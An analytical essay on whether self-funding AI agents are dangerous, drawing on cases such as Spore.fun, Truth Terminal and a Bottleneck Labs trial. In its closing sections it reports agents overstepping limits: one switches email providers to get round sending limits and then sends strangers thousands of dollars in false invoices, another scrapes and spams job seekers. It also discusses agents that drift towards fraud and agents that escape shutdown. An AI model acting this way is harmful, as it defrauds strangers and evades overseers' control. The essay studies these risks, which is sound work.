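# Self-funding as a test for dangerous AI agents: harmless bots that earn and dangerous agents that do not

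## What self-funding is and why it was taken as a sign of danger

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Running one costs money, which usually comes from a person, company or state, called the agent's sponsor. A self-funding agent needs no sponsor because its own income covers the full cost of running it over a stated period. Some accounts of dangerous AI treat self-funding as the mark of danger, reasoning that nobody can switch off an agent that needs no one else's money. This is an example of a resource test, a rule that classes an agent as dangerous by how it gets money or computing power.

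In September 2026, about twelve days into its run, an agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looking for freelance work to pay its own running costs. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes how the exchange led to a small commission. Pip is not known to have done anything worse than send unsolicited email. A year earlier, a group used Claude agents to do most of the hands-on work of a spying campaign. Anthropic, which makes Claude, linked the group to the Chinese state. The agents in that campaign earned nothing because the group paid for them.

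One agent earned money, or at least tried to, and did no harm, while others were funded entirely by a sponsor and did a good deal of harm. Whether such cases refute the test depends on what the test is supposed to show.

### What an agent costs to run

Most of an agent's bill is usually for inference, which is running the trained model to produce its next output. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and agents use many tokens because the model reprocesses the record of what has happened so far at each step. Other costs include paid tools such as search or email services, a rented server to run the agent's program, and the fees that card processors and blockchains charge on each payment. Failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones but bring in no money.

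Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, gather these items into a break-even condition. An agent supports itself when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud services + transactions + retries.

In their opening figure, an agent designs a poster, takes $5 for it and pays $0.75 in running costs. If $0.75 is the cost of one attempt and the customer pays only for a poster worth having, an agent that succeeds with probability p covers its costs when 5p ≥ 0.75, or p ≥ 0.15. It can therefore fail on five posters out of six and still cover its costs. Fixed costs make this harder. With a server at $7 a day and a success rate of one half, each attempt clears $1.75 on average, so the agent needs four commissions a day to break even, and finding the customers may well be harder than making the posters.

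One set of real accounts looks much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents, each running on a different leading model, got $300 and a computer apiece and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on real-world transactions, and had no revenue. One of them had sent strangers over $12,000 in invoices for work it never did, which the experimenters voided at once. Spending averaged roughly $150 per agent per day, so an agent with only its $300 to live on would have had a runway (the time it can run on what it already holds) of about two days. Together the seven spent around $1,000 more than the $2,100 they started with, so somebody else must have covered the rest. They were therefore subsidized agents, meaning agents that run because a sponsor pays.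 Three days is a short time to build a business, and the result is only weak evidence of what the same models might earn in a year.

The word "expected" in the break-even condition refers to an average, so an agent can be profitable on average and still go broke in a bad week if its runway is short. Conversely, a trading bot that has one lucky month is self-funding over that month but perhaps not over any longer period, so the definition has to name the period. Qu and colleagues set a fairly low bar. They think it is enough for an agent to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time.

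Whether an agent funds itself also depends on whose money counts as income. Fees, trading profits and tips from strangers clearly count, while a top-up from the person who launched the agent does not. An admirer who sends the agent $500 every month because the project is amusing falls in between. If that money covers most of the agent's bills, the admirer is effectively a sponsor, and can stop paying at will.

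### Degrees of independence

Qu and colleagues arrange agents on four levels, since few are wholly dependent or wholly independent. The lowest is the sponsor-bound agent, which runs for as long as someone else pays. The highest is the fully self-sovereign agent, which earns money, buys its own computing, changes its strategy when the old one stops working and starts new copies of itself, all without human involvement. They find no agent at the highest level yet. They count two projects as partial cases: Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents issue digital tokens to raise money and then produce successor agents. Most systems of this sort have a single source of income, typically a joke currency, and one change in a platform's rules could end that income.

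Self-funding is a narrower property than self-sovereignty. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes agents with a "digital metabolism", meaning that they earn income from trading or selling analysis and spend money on inference, computing and storage. Such an agent usually still has an owner, who holds the keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus, just as a profitable shop that pays its own rent still has a proprietor.

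The better-known ancestor of the resource test is a definition from 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the evaluation group METR, define autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
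- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognize when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Making money comes first on the list, but it is only one of four abilities. An agent can have all four without ever earning money if a sponsor pays its costs, and a bot that earns money every day may be unable to install itself anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves money out of its short description of ARA, which covers only creating or maintaining copies or variants of the system.

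Kinniment and colleagues were worried about scale. They asked what a system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, and pointed out that even crude threats such as ransomware become serious at that size. Money matters here because it buys growth. This fits a little awkwardly with the break-even condition, since an agent that exactly covers its costs can keep running but has nothing left over to grow with. The fear that self-funding agents might multiply is therefore about agents with a healthy surplus, which are a smaller class.

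### The argument for the test

Set out in steps, the case for treating self-funding as the mark of danger is short.

1. An agent needs computing power, and computing power costs money.
2. Whoever pays can stop the agent by ceasing to pay.
3. A self-funding agent has no such payer.
4. An agent that nobody can stop is dangerous.

The test's defender concludes from these points that a self-funding agent is dangerous. Enthusiasts for such agents accept much of the same description but welcome it. Conway Research publishes software for building "automatons," which it defines as self-improving, self-replicating agents that require no human operator. It says of an automaton that "if it cannot pay, it stops existing."

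Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because even when an agent runs on stolen servers and pays nothing, someone else pays for them. Premise 2 describes a cut-off, which means stopping an agent by withholding the money or computing power it needs. This premise also holds, but a cut-off can take time to work. If a sponsor has prepaid a year of server time, refusing to pay for the next year won't stop the agent this week. The delay depends on the agent's runway, which is how long it can keep running on the money and computing power it already has. A subsidized agent with large reserves may therefore take longer to stop than a self-funding one that needs each sale to keep running.

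Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because self-funding agents do have payers, namely their customers. An agent that sells everything it makes to one company is self-funding by the definition above, and that company can stop it by buying elsewhere. Payers would lose this power if the agent had many customers, none of whom mattered much and who had no way of acting together. Earning money is a rough proxy for having customers like that.

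The larger problem is the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Premise 3 rules out one way of stopping an agent, but premise 4 is about agents that nobody can stop in any way. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that the payer was the only one who could have stopped the agent, and this is ordinarily false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins AI to cryptocurrency, rejects the common sales pitch that giving an agent a wallet makes it autonomous. A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, but an operator can still shut down the model or the servers on which the agent depends. A company that sells inference can also refuse a customer who pays on time.

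People are building systems that would make the extra premise truer. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes computing networks with no central owner that sell inference by automatic contract, together with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. An agent can generate its own keys inside one, and then nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them or sign in its place. An agent running there on its own income would come much closer to what premise 4 describes, but mostly because of the sealed keys and the ownerless network. If the same agent, with the same income, ran on an ordinary rented server, the hosting company could switch it off in an afternoon.

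Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has given a different reason for alarm. In February 2026, ForkLog reported that Buterin had replied to a post by Sigil, the pseudonymous developer behind the automaton, and objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. On this view, a human funder matters because someone who has to keep finding the money will keep asking whether the agent does anything useful. Buterin thought that agents built to fend for themselves were producing "slop" when they could have been solving people's problems. This argument doesn't assume that no one can stop the agent, so the objections to premises 3 and 4 don't apply to it. But customers give feedback too, and an agent that must sell its work every day may hear from people more often than one whose sponsor keeps paying without checking on it. How good that feedback is depends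 on what the agent sells, since people also pay agents that swindle them.

### Three claims that are easily confused

"Self-funding is a sign of danger" can mean three different things, and different evidence bears on each.

The sufficiency claim is that every self-funding agent is dangerous. One harmless example would refute it, even one as modest as Plantoid, a sculpture funded by tips. The four premises above concern this claim.

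The necessity claim is that every dangerous agent is self-funding, or equivalently that any agent with a sponsor is safe. One dangerous agent with a sponsor is enough to refute it. People often infer this claim from the four premises, but it doesn't follow from them without the further premise that the sponsor of a dangerous agent is both able and willing to stop paying. The spying campaign gives clear reason to doubt that the sponsor would be willing.

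The raised-risk claim is that a self-funding agent is more likely to be dangerous than a subsidized one, or P(dangerous | self-funding) > P(dangerous | subsidized). A single case can't refute this, just as one healthy old smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and cancer. Refuting it would require comparing the share of self-funding agents that are dangerous with the share of subsidized agents that are.

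Self-funding agents may be more likely to be dangerous than subsidized ones, yet self-funding can still be a poor test for danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 self-funding agents and 500 of 100,000 subsidized agents are dangerous. The danger rate is then 2 per cent among self-funding agents and 0.5 per cent among subsidized ones, a fourfold difference. But a test that flags every self-funding agent would produce 980 false positives, harmless agents marked as dangerous. It would also produce 500 false negatives, missing about 96 per cent of the 520 dangerous agents. Showing that self-funding goes with a higher risk is therefore not enough to defend it as a test.

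Even comparing rates can mislead, because more able agents are probably more likely both to make money and to be capable of serious harm. Self-funding agents would then be more dangerous on average even if the funding itself made no difference. A more useful claim is that, among equally able agents, those that earn their funding do more harm than those that are subsidized. This claim could be false even if self-funding agents are more dangerous on average. It is also much harder to check because it requires measuring ability, as a capability test does. Such a test classes an agent as dangerous based on what it can do, usually measured on set tasks.

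### What counts as dangerous

None of the three claims can be assessed until "dangerous" has a definite meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, offers a useful starting point. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt), and from this derives three grades of loss of control. "Deviation" is harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very costly. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

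Their scales were made for loss of control, but they also apply to other kinds of harm. Cheap software can do a very small injury to a very large number of people, so it helps to separate severity, meaning how badly each victim suffers, from reach, meaning how many victims there are. The third measure is how difficult the harm is to stop. An agent is dangerous if it is likely enough to do severe or widespread harm, and if people would struggle to stop that harm in time. "Likely enough" is vague, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Stix and colleagues take one of theirs from the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one.

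An agent's danger cannot be defined only by how hard it is to stop. If it were, premise 4 would be true by definition, and a sculpture that nobody could unplug would count as being as dangerous as a bioweapon. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment, by contrast, were easy to stop, and their deviation made them a nuisance rather than a danger. They sent 2,797 spam emails in three days, a fairly wide reach, but each recipient suffered little harm, and the experimenters could stop the emails by disabling the accounts.

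Under the definition used here, an agent is hard to stop if it is hard for the people who want the harm to end, whether victims, service providers or authorities. The spies of 2025 could have stopped their own agents quickly, but the targets who suffered the harm could not. A defender of the resource test might prefer to count only agents that are hard for everyone to stop, including the sponsor. Hardly any subsidized agent would then be dangerous, but the necessity claim would be true by definition, and the test would overlook harm to people who cannot stop the agent themselves.

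Misuse is harm that an agent does because its sponsor wants it done, while loss of control is harm from an agent that the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop. Kinniment and colleagues raised both risks in 2023. They wrote that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) could amplify systems that people deploy to cause harm, as well as systems that cause harm by themselves after a severe failure of alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend.

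Official definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the system must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A self-funding agent that had spread itself over a dozen hosting companies, so that shutting it down took three weeks of telephone calls, would plausibly meet the European definition but fall well short of the stricter one. Defenders of the resource test who cite such an agent should say which definition they mean.

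A defender of the test can use this distinction to reply that spying is misuse, while the test was only ever about loss of control. The reply is fair, but it narrows the necessity claim to the claim that every agent beyond control is self-funding. The test then doesn't cover agents that do what a malicious sponsor wants. A subsidized agent that its own sponsor cannot control would refute the narrower claim.

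Some cases are both misuse and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control can be accidental or intentional, and that it could result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Someone who launches an agent to commit fraud, gives it a full wallet and then destroys the keys has both misused it and put it beyond control. Asking whether the sponsor wants the harm and whether the people responsible can still stop it sorts such cases better than a single label. Whether cutting off the agent's money is a workable response depends on both answers. In plain misuse, the sponsor could stop paying but does not want to. In loss of control, the sponsor may be desperate to stop the agent, but withholding money helps only if the agent still needs that money and would soon run out.

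## Self-funding bots that do no serious harm

The sufficiency claim, that every self-funding agent is dangerous, has fewer good counterexamples than it seems to. A counterexample has to be an agent, cover its own costs and do little harm, and most of the bots that people mention fail at least one of these conditions. Each case depends on who pays, who holds the keys to the money, what the money buys and who lost by it.

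### A tipped sculpture and a trading program

Plantoid is a metal flower with a bitcoin wallet, first shown in 2015 by Okhaos, an art collective founded by the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi. Its leaves unfurl one by one as people send it money, according to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*, and when its balance reaches a set amount, it displays light and colour to signal that it can pay for a successor. A smart contract, a blockchain program that runs automatically when its conditions are met, then commissions people to build the successor. Myers (2015), in *Plantoid*, quotes a project page that puts the threshold at perhaps $1,000. The artists who build a Plantoid get a share of its tips and of its descendants' tips, so they have a reason to make it attractive.

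When CoinDesk wrote about the first Plantoid, it had taken $3.38 in online tips, about a three-hundredth of the $1,000. Wood (2015) reports that a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer that draws a few watts, controls the sculpture. At 4 watts and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 58 cents a month, so $3.38 would keep the computer on for nearly six months. In practice, whoever exhibits the sculpture presumably pays the bill, and the tips go towards the successor. The series has continued, since Gazelli Art House's *Primavera De Filippi* shows a Plantoid16 from 2023, but it is unclear from the number alone how many of the sixteen were funded by tips. The worst that can happen to a visitor is to lose a few dollars they chose to give.

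A simple trading bot can fund itself without attracting fans. Suppose its only rule is to buy $200 of some cryptocurrency whenever the price drops 1 per cent and to sell that purchase once the price has risen 1 per cent. It contains no AI model, so there is no inference to pay for. The figures are invented, but their proportions are reasonable. The owner puts $4,000 into an exchange account and rents a server for $6 a month. The exchange charges 0.1 per cent on each purchase and each sale. Each completed trade earns $2.00 before fees of about $0.40, leaving $1.60. Four completed trades a month therefore cover the server.

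| | Calm month | Falling month |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | 30 | 12 |
| Profit on them after fees | $48.00 | $19.20 |
| Loss on coins bought but not yet sold | −$25.00 | −$90.00 |
| Server | −$6.00 | −$6.00 |
| Result | +$17.00 | −$76.80 |

The bot funds itself in the first month but not in the second. This makes no practical difference, because its $4,000 would pay for the server for 55 years even if it never traded again. The same $4,000 in a savings account at 4 per cent would earn about $13 a month, more than twice the cost of the server, so a computer attached to a savings account is self-funding by the definition. Software can pass the test because it is cheap to run and was given money at the start, neither of which has much to do with its capabilities.

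Agents built on AI models cost much more to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions systems that run for about a dollar an hour, or $720 a month. At that rate, the $23 the bot earned in the calm month, before server costs, would last 23 hours. The same paper cites a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 from them in a week, or around ten cents a post. At a dollar an hour, it would have cost $168 to run that week and made a profit of about $32, though this combines figures from two different systems. The only harm reported was a large number of blog posts that nobody had asked for.

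### Bitcoin as a life form

The owner of a trading bot can turn it off, and so can the company that rents out the server. Bitcoin has no single owner or server company that can do this. Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, described it as the first example of a new form of life in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), an essay about running governments by prediction market. He wrote: "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive."

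Bitcoin miners run computers that check and record transactions, and the network's rules reward them with new coins and fees from users. Users pay directly through the fees, and everyone who holds bitcoin pays indirectly because new coins dilute the old ones. Each user holds the keys to their own coins, and there is no master key or central treasury to seize. Miners use the income to buy more computing. If the reward falls below some miners' electricity bills, those miners leave and the rules make the remaining work easier, so the network shrinks rather than going bankrupt as a company would. Merkle thought the only realistic way to kill the network was to let it "starve to death" by making its service so obsolete that nobody would pay for it.

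Merkle overstates the case a little, because developers and miners do change Bitcoin's software when enough of them agree. Still, of all self-funding systems, Bitcoin comes closest to being one that nobody can stop. It is a poor example of a harmless one, because mining uses a great deal of electricity and extortionists like to be paid in bitcoin. But the network does only one narrow job, and does it the same way for a charity as for a blackmailer. Merkle expected others to build life forms of this kind, even a government, each following "whatever rules were programmed into it." How worrying such a system was would depend mainly on those rules.

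### Truth Terminal's money

Truth Terminal does use an AI model. Andy Ayrey made it by fine-tuning an open model, Llama 70B, on his own conversations with Claude. Helm, a reporter for *The Information*, describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. The bot began posting jokes and musings on X in June 2024, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen soon noticed it and asked what it would do with a grant. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot posted requests for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve in case it became less able to make money. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July.

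A gift from a stranger counts as income, but one this large is closer to an endowment, since it would pay for nearly six years of running the bot at a dollar an hour. In October, somebody also launched a joke currency called GOAT, named after a mock religion in the bot's posts, and sent the bot about 1.93 million tokens. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, notes that the tokens' total value passed a million dollars when the price reached $0.52.

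Truth Terminal posted the material that inspired the GOAT coin and then endorsed it, but it did not create the coin. Lazar reports that a person created it and that nobody knew who, and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports Ayrey's admission that neither Ayrey nor the bot had done so. The popular story at the time was that an AI had launched its own currency and got rich, and even a research paper, *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), wrongly states that the bot issued GOAT.

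The bot did not control the money either. According to Lazar, it could act only through Ayrey, who filtered out racist posts, chose which messages it would answer and carried out its transactions. Ayrey could also have shut it down at any time. When the bot supposedly registered a website for GOAT, a human had to get it through the registrar's security check and then fix a fault with the domain, according to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*. ChainCatcher reported that a foundation later took over the wallet with the stated hope of eventually making the bot autonomous, which put several people in control of the money instead of one.

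People did lose money in a scam linked to Truth Terminal. Ayrey reported losing access to an X account on 28 October 2024, and a hacker then used it to get people to buy $400,000 of a scam token. According to Protos, some people doubted that he had been hacked. If he was, the thief exploited the bot's fame, as thieves exploit the fame of singers and footballers, and the theft had nothing to do with the bot's income.

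### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is a more serious test of the claim, because its agents earned money, held their own keys and produced offspring. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out computing inside trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a sort of "Hunger Games" for AI agents. Hu and Rong studied it for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the first agent, tracing payments on the blockchain and interviewing core developers twice.

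Each agent was a program built on a language model, with a memory, a wallet and an account on X. The sealed hardware prevented anyone from accessing its keys. An agent first issued a memecoin, a token whose only use is speculation, and then posted to attract buyers. It paid the rent on its hardware with the money the token brought in. If the token's valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied its settings, randomly changed details such as its posting frequency or prompt wording, and started one or more children, each with its own wallet and token. An agent that did not reach that valuation within a set period, for example 14 days, had to self-destruct, and its remaining money went into a common fund.

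The $500,000 valuation is the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. With a billion tokens, a single sale at a twentieth of a cent per token produces that valuation, even if the buyer spent only ten dollars. An agent could therefore qualify for children while having very little cash.

The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four, and the fifth had one, which had no children. *Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes that a family of agents can persist only while new copies start up faster than old ones get taken down. Spore.fun managed this for two generations and then dwindled, although no authority had set out to stop it. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were gone. The original agent survived, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token valued at $1.1 million.

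Part of the trouble came from "snipers," some of them bots and some human. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches, which are visible to anyone on a public blockchain. When a parent launched a child's token, the snipers bought up the initial supply in the same block (batch of transactions), before ordinary buyers could get any. This wiped out the first launches. The developers' first fix spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had touched least, but it also hurt legitimate buyers, who complained of a swindle announced in advance. A later version launched candidates at random, dropped any with a suspicious pattern of early buying, and published the address only when the buying looked natural.

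Some of what Hu and Rong saw had little to do with money. Trolls found they could get an agent to repeat an insult by repeating it themselves until it filled the agent's memory. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but when a developer proposed letting the public contribute to their children's settings, Eve's posts welcomed the idea and Adam's rejected it. Tong then drew up separate rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants were to launch with no protection against snipers, which would leave their buyers exposed too.

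Sealing the keys protected the agents' money from seizure, but X and the developers could still have stopped the agents. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative, which would leave them unable to post and attract buyers. The developers also had a kill switch that worked on any agent.

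### Whether a human keyholder disqualifies them

A defender of the resource test can say that most of these bots aren't really self-funding, because a person holds the account. This fairly describes Truth Terminal and the trading bot, and probably the early Plantoid. Myers pointed out in 2015 that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage bitcoin balances, so something outside the blockchain had to connect the bitcoin tips to the Ethereum contract that was supposed to spend them.

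The definition of self-funding, though, depends on whose income covers the costs, not on who could confiscate that income. A defender of the test could add a requirement that the agent hold its own keys. Truth Terminal would then no longer be a counterexample, but the test would exclude almost every bot that makes money today, and Spore.fun's agents would still meet the new requirement.

Human control can also lapse without anyone deciding to give it up. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical family who have a death certificate, a will and a court order but can't stop their late father's agent from trading, because only he had the key. According to the paper, an agent on a blockchain freezes when it runs out of money, and anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, starts it again. How the owner's death affects the risk depends on the software. The trading bot above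 would go on buying at 1 per cent down and selling at 1 per cent up, and would remain as harmless as before. An agent that learns from what it reads, as Adam and Eve did, could turn into something its owner would have switched off. Both would have lost their keyholder and might earn the same income, so neither fact distinguishes the safe one from the risky one.

### Whether they are agents

One objection is that Plantoid, the trading bot and Bitcoin can't refute a claim about AI agents, because an AI agent is by definition built on an AI model and they contain none. This objection is correct, but limited in scope.

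This reply creates a problem for the defender, however. The argument for the test does not mention a model, and its first three premises, which are about who pays for computing, apply equally to a metal flower with a wallet. If the flower is harmless and an AI agent with the same income is not, the difference must lie in what the agent can do, and the defender has added a capability test without acknowledging it.

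Truth Terminal is harder to classify. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey wondered whether the agent was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot itself, and described picking among alternative continuations of its text by hand. Because its creator selects its outputs and makes its payments, Truth Terminal does rather little on its own, and it seems best not to use it as evidence. The agents of Spore.fun wrote and posted without anyone choosing their words, and their launches and reproduction ran by rule. Their independence was imperfect, since the developers stepped in to fix the launch procedure, but a definition of AI agents that excluded them would exclude almost everything else too.

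### Who loses money

The remaining objection is that these bots aren't harmless. There is something in it, particularly for the ones that trade or issue tokens.

Sniping is the clearest case of a bot that profits at other people's expense. New memecoins often sell along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each token sold and lowers it when holders sell back. Suppose the price in dollars is the number of tokens sold so far divided by a million. A sniper buys the first 100,000 tokens for $5,000, and ordinary buyers then pay $15,000 for the next 100,000. The sniper immediately sells its tokens back for $15,000, a profit of $10,000. This returns the price to where it was before the others bought, so they can sell their tokens for only $5,000, a loss of $10,000. Split among 200 buyers, the loss would average $50 each. Hu and Rong describe this kind of damage but put no figure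 on it.

The agents that snipers preyed on weren't innocent either. A memecoin pays no dividend, so buyers as a group can't get back any money that an agent takes out to rent hardware. Some buyers profit because others lose more. Roberts (2026) listed drops of 91 per cent for a coin called Dogwifhat, 93 per cent for Donald Trump's $TRUMP and 99 per cent for $LIBRA, which the Argentine president Javier Milei had promoted. None of these was an AI agent's token, so the problem seems to lie with memecoins in general. It would be odd to call Spore.fun dangerous just because its agents sold memecoins, when presidents have promoted them too.

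Not all trading is like sniping. The bot in the monthly account buys from people who want to sell and sells to people who want to buy, and if they trade for their own reasons, they may be content with the price. It also cannot move its orders ahead of other traders' orders. A resource test could not distinguish a patient trading bot from a predatory one if their accounts were identical.

Bots can also take up people's time. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on the iLands platform, most of which asked to be paid for something. One agent, Yun, had received no orders in 26 days, so its sponsor was presumably still covering its costs. A self-funding agent could send the same emails and annoy people just as much.

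The harm from these bots is mild, limited in reach and fairly easy to stop. The losses are mostly modest sums that people chose to gamble, and anyone can avoid them by not buying. A few people may well have lost far more than they could afford, and Hu and Rong question whether buyers were adequately warned that they were trading with software. Lazar's larger worry is that bots that are harmless individually may set each other off. GOAT's rise came partly from automated accounts reacting to one another, and Lazar expects new versions of the "flash crashes" that high-speed trading programs have caused in stock markets. If so, many individually harmless bots could together make a market harmful. Regulators would then have to look at how the bots interact, because a bot can take part in a crash whether or not it covers its own costs.

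### Where the argument breaks

Of these cases, only Spore.fun clearly refutes the claim that self-funding is sufficient to make an agent dangerous. Its surviving agent was built on a language model, paid for its hardware with money from strangers, had keys that nobody could extract and had created child agents. It did no harm that anyone would call severe. The blog-writing agent may be a second counterexample, if its costs were as low as a dollar an hour.

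Premise 3, that no payer can stop a self-funding agent, holds up better than one might expect. Spore.fun's payers were scattered speculators, none of whom could have stopped a particular agent by refusing to pay. Together they did cut off many agents by losing interest in their tokens, but their interest followed fashion, so a dangerous agent with a popular token would have outlived a harmless one with an unpopular token. The argument fails at the next step, because X and the developers could each have stopped the agents in minutes.

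Premise 4 is that an agent nobody can stop is dangerous. Testing it requires a different kind of example, and Bitcoin comes closest. Bitcoin does real harm, but through the electricity that mining uses and what people choose to do with the coins. A network that was just as hard to stop, but did something useless and used little electricity, would harm nobody.

Spore.fun provides limited evidence because it ran for five generations on models from late 2024, and its agents' main skill was posting jokes about cryptocurrency. They may have been harmless largely because they couldn't do much else. A defender of the test could fairly argue that a far more capable agent with the same wallet would be dangerous. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the effect of greater ability, since the wallet would be the same.

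## Whether the need to earn makes a harmless bot dangerous

A defender of the resource test can accept that Spore.fun's agents did little harm but argue that they were harmless only for now. On this view, an agent that has to pay its own bills will try different ways of earning and keep whichever pays best, and sooner or later that will be something harmful. Qu and colleagues make this argument in some detail in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. If they are right, a bot's good record is weak evidence that it will stay harmless, and there may be good reason for the test to flag it.

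### The drift argument

The argument needs three premises.

1. The agent changes what it does according to what brings in money.
2. Some harmful activity pays better than the honest work open to the agent.
3. Nothing else stops the agent from taking it up.

If all three hold, the agent will drift towards harm even if its developer launched it for an innocent purpose. Qu and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop in which the agent tracks its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its methods, tests it, puts it into use, and reverses it if results get worse. If phishing emails raise profits and don't lead to bans, the agent keeps sending them. Qu and colleagues cite existing uses of language models for spam and phishing, which show that models can do such work but not that an agent would drift into it.

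Premise 1 does not hold for a fixed-rule bot. The 1 per cent trading bot will lose money all through a falling month without ever turning to fraud, because its program gives it no other way to act. The drift argument therefore gives no reason to flag it. A family of bots, however, can drift even if no single member learns anything. With enough generations, Spore.fun's random changes and its valuation threshold for reproducing could favour whatever raised money, much as drug resistance spreads among bacteria. A solitary trading bot cannot drift this way because it has no descendants, and Spore.fun reached only five generations.

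Premise 2 does not distinguish between needing to earn and trying to earn as much as possible. An agent that costs $24 a day to run and makes $30 a day honestly has met its need. It would be drawn to a fraud that pays $300 a day only if it wanted to do more than cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write about agents "optimizing for sustained revenue", and assume that the developer sets this goal and the agent never rewrites it. Most of the pressure in their argument therefore comes from the goal, not from the need to earn. A subsidized agent with the same goal would have the same reason to prefer the fraud.

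Qu and colleagues don't fully accept premise 3 themselves. They think good alignment can make an agent less likely to break the law even when that would be profitable, though they don't expect it to work every time. Reputation may also restrain agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) uses a theoretical model of markets in which AI agents sell services, and finds that an agent may stay honest without legal enforcement if a damaged reputation takes a long time to rebuild.

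Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent with a good record earns $20 a day, while a newcomer starts at $5 a day and takes 60 days to climb steadily to $20. An agent that cheats and has to start again loses an average of $15/2 = $7.50 a day for 60 days, or $450. It would therefore gain from a $1,000 fraud but not from a $200 one. The model also includes deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. A $600 deposit would raise the break-even point to $1,050, just enough to deter the larger fraud.

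This restraint weakens when an agent is nearly broke. If its money will run out in three days, it won't last long enough to earn most of that $450, so even the $200 fraud may look worthwhile. The danger comes from being short of money with no one likely to provide more, which many self-funding agents will face at some point but a prosperous one will not. Reputation also does little to protect people who were never going to be customers, such as the recipients of spam.

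### Agents with orders to make money

The seven-agent trial that Bottleneck Labs reported in September 2026 looks at first like an example of drift. Each agent had $300, a computer, an email address and a way to take card payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that audited public software code. It emailed free reports to the code's owners, hoping to sell them longer ones. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider, which soon blocked it as well. The agent then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. It sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each for audits that nobody had ordered. According to Bottleneck Labs, the agent asked in its written reasoning whether this was too aggressive and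 concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action."

Those invoices came to $12,350. A second agent, running on Grok 4.5, also sent invoices after reaching an email limit. Its invoices came to $81, bringing the total to $12,431. It had already collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the Hacker News forum to advertise a résumé service, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. Despite their emails, the seven agents drew only 11 genuine visitors in total.

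The Qwen agent fits the drift argument fairly well, since it responded to each obstacle with a more objectionable tactic. The other agents fit it less well. Five sent no invoices, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours at a stretch. One run per model is too few to tell how much of this difference came from the models and how much from luck.

The agents also had no need to earn. They did not pay for their own inference, and their balances fell only by what they spent on real-world transactions. An agent that slept for the full three days would have kept its $300 and still been running at the end. Two of the agents sent false invoices, but not because they had to fund themselves. The instruction is a more likely cause.

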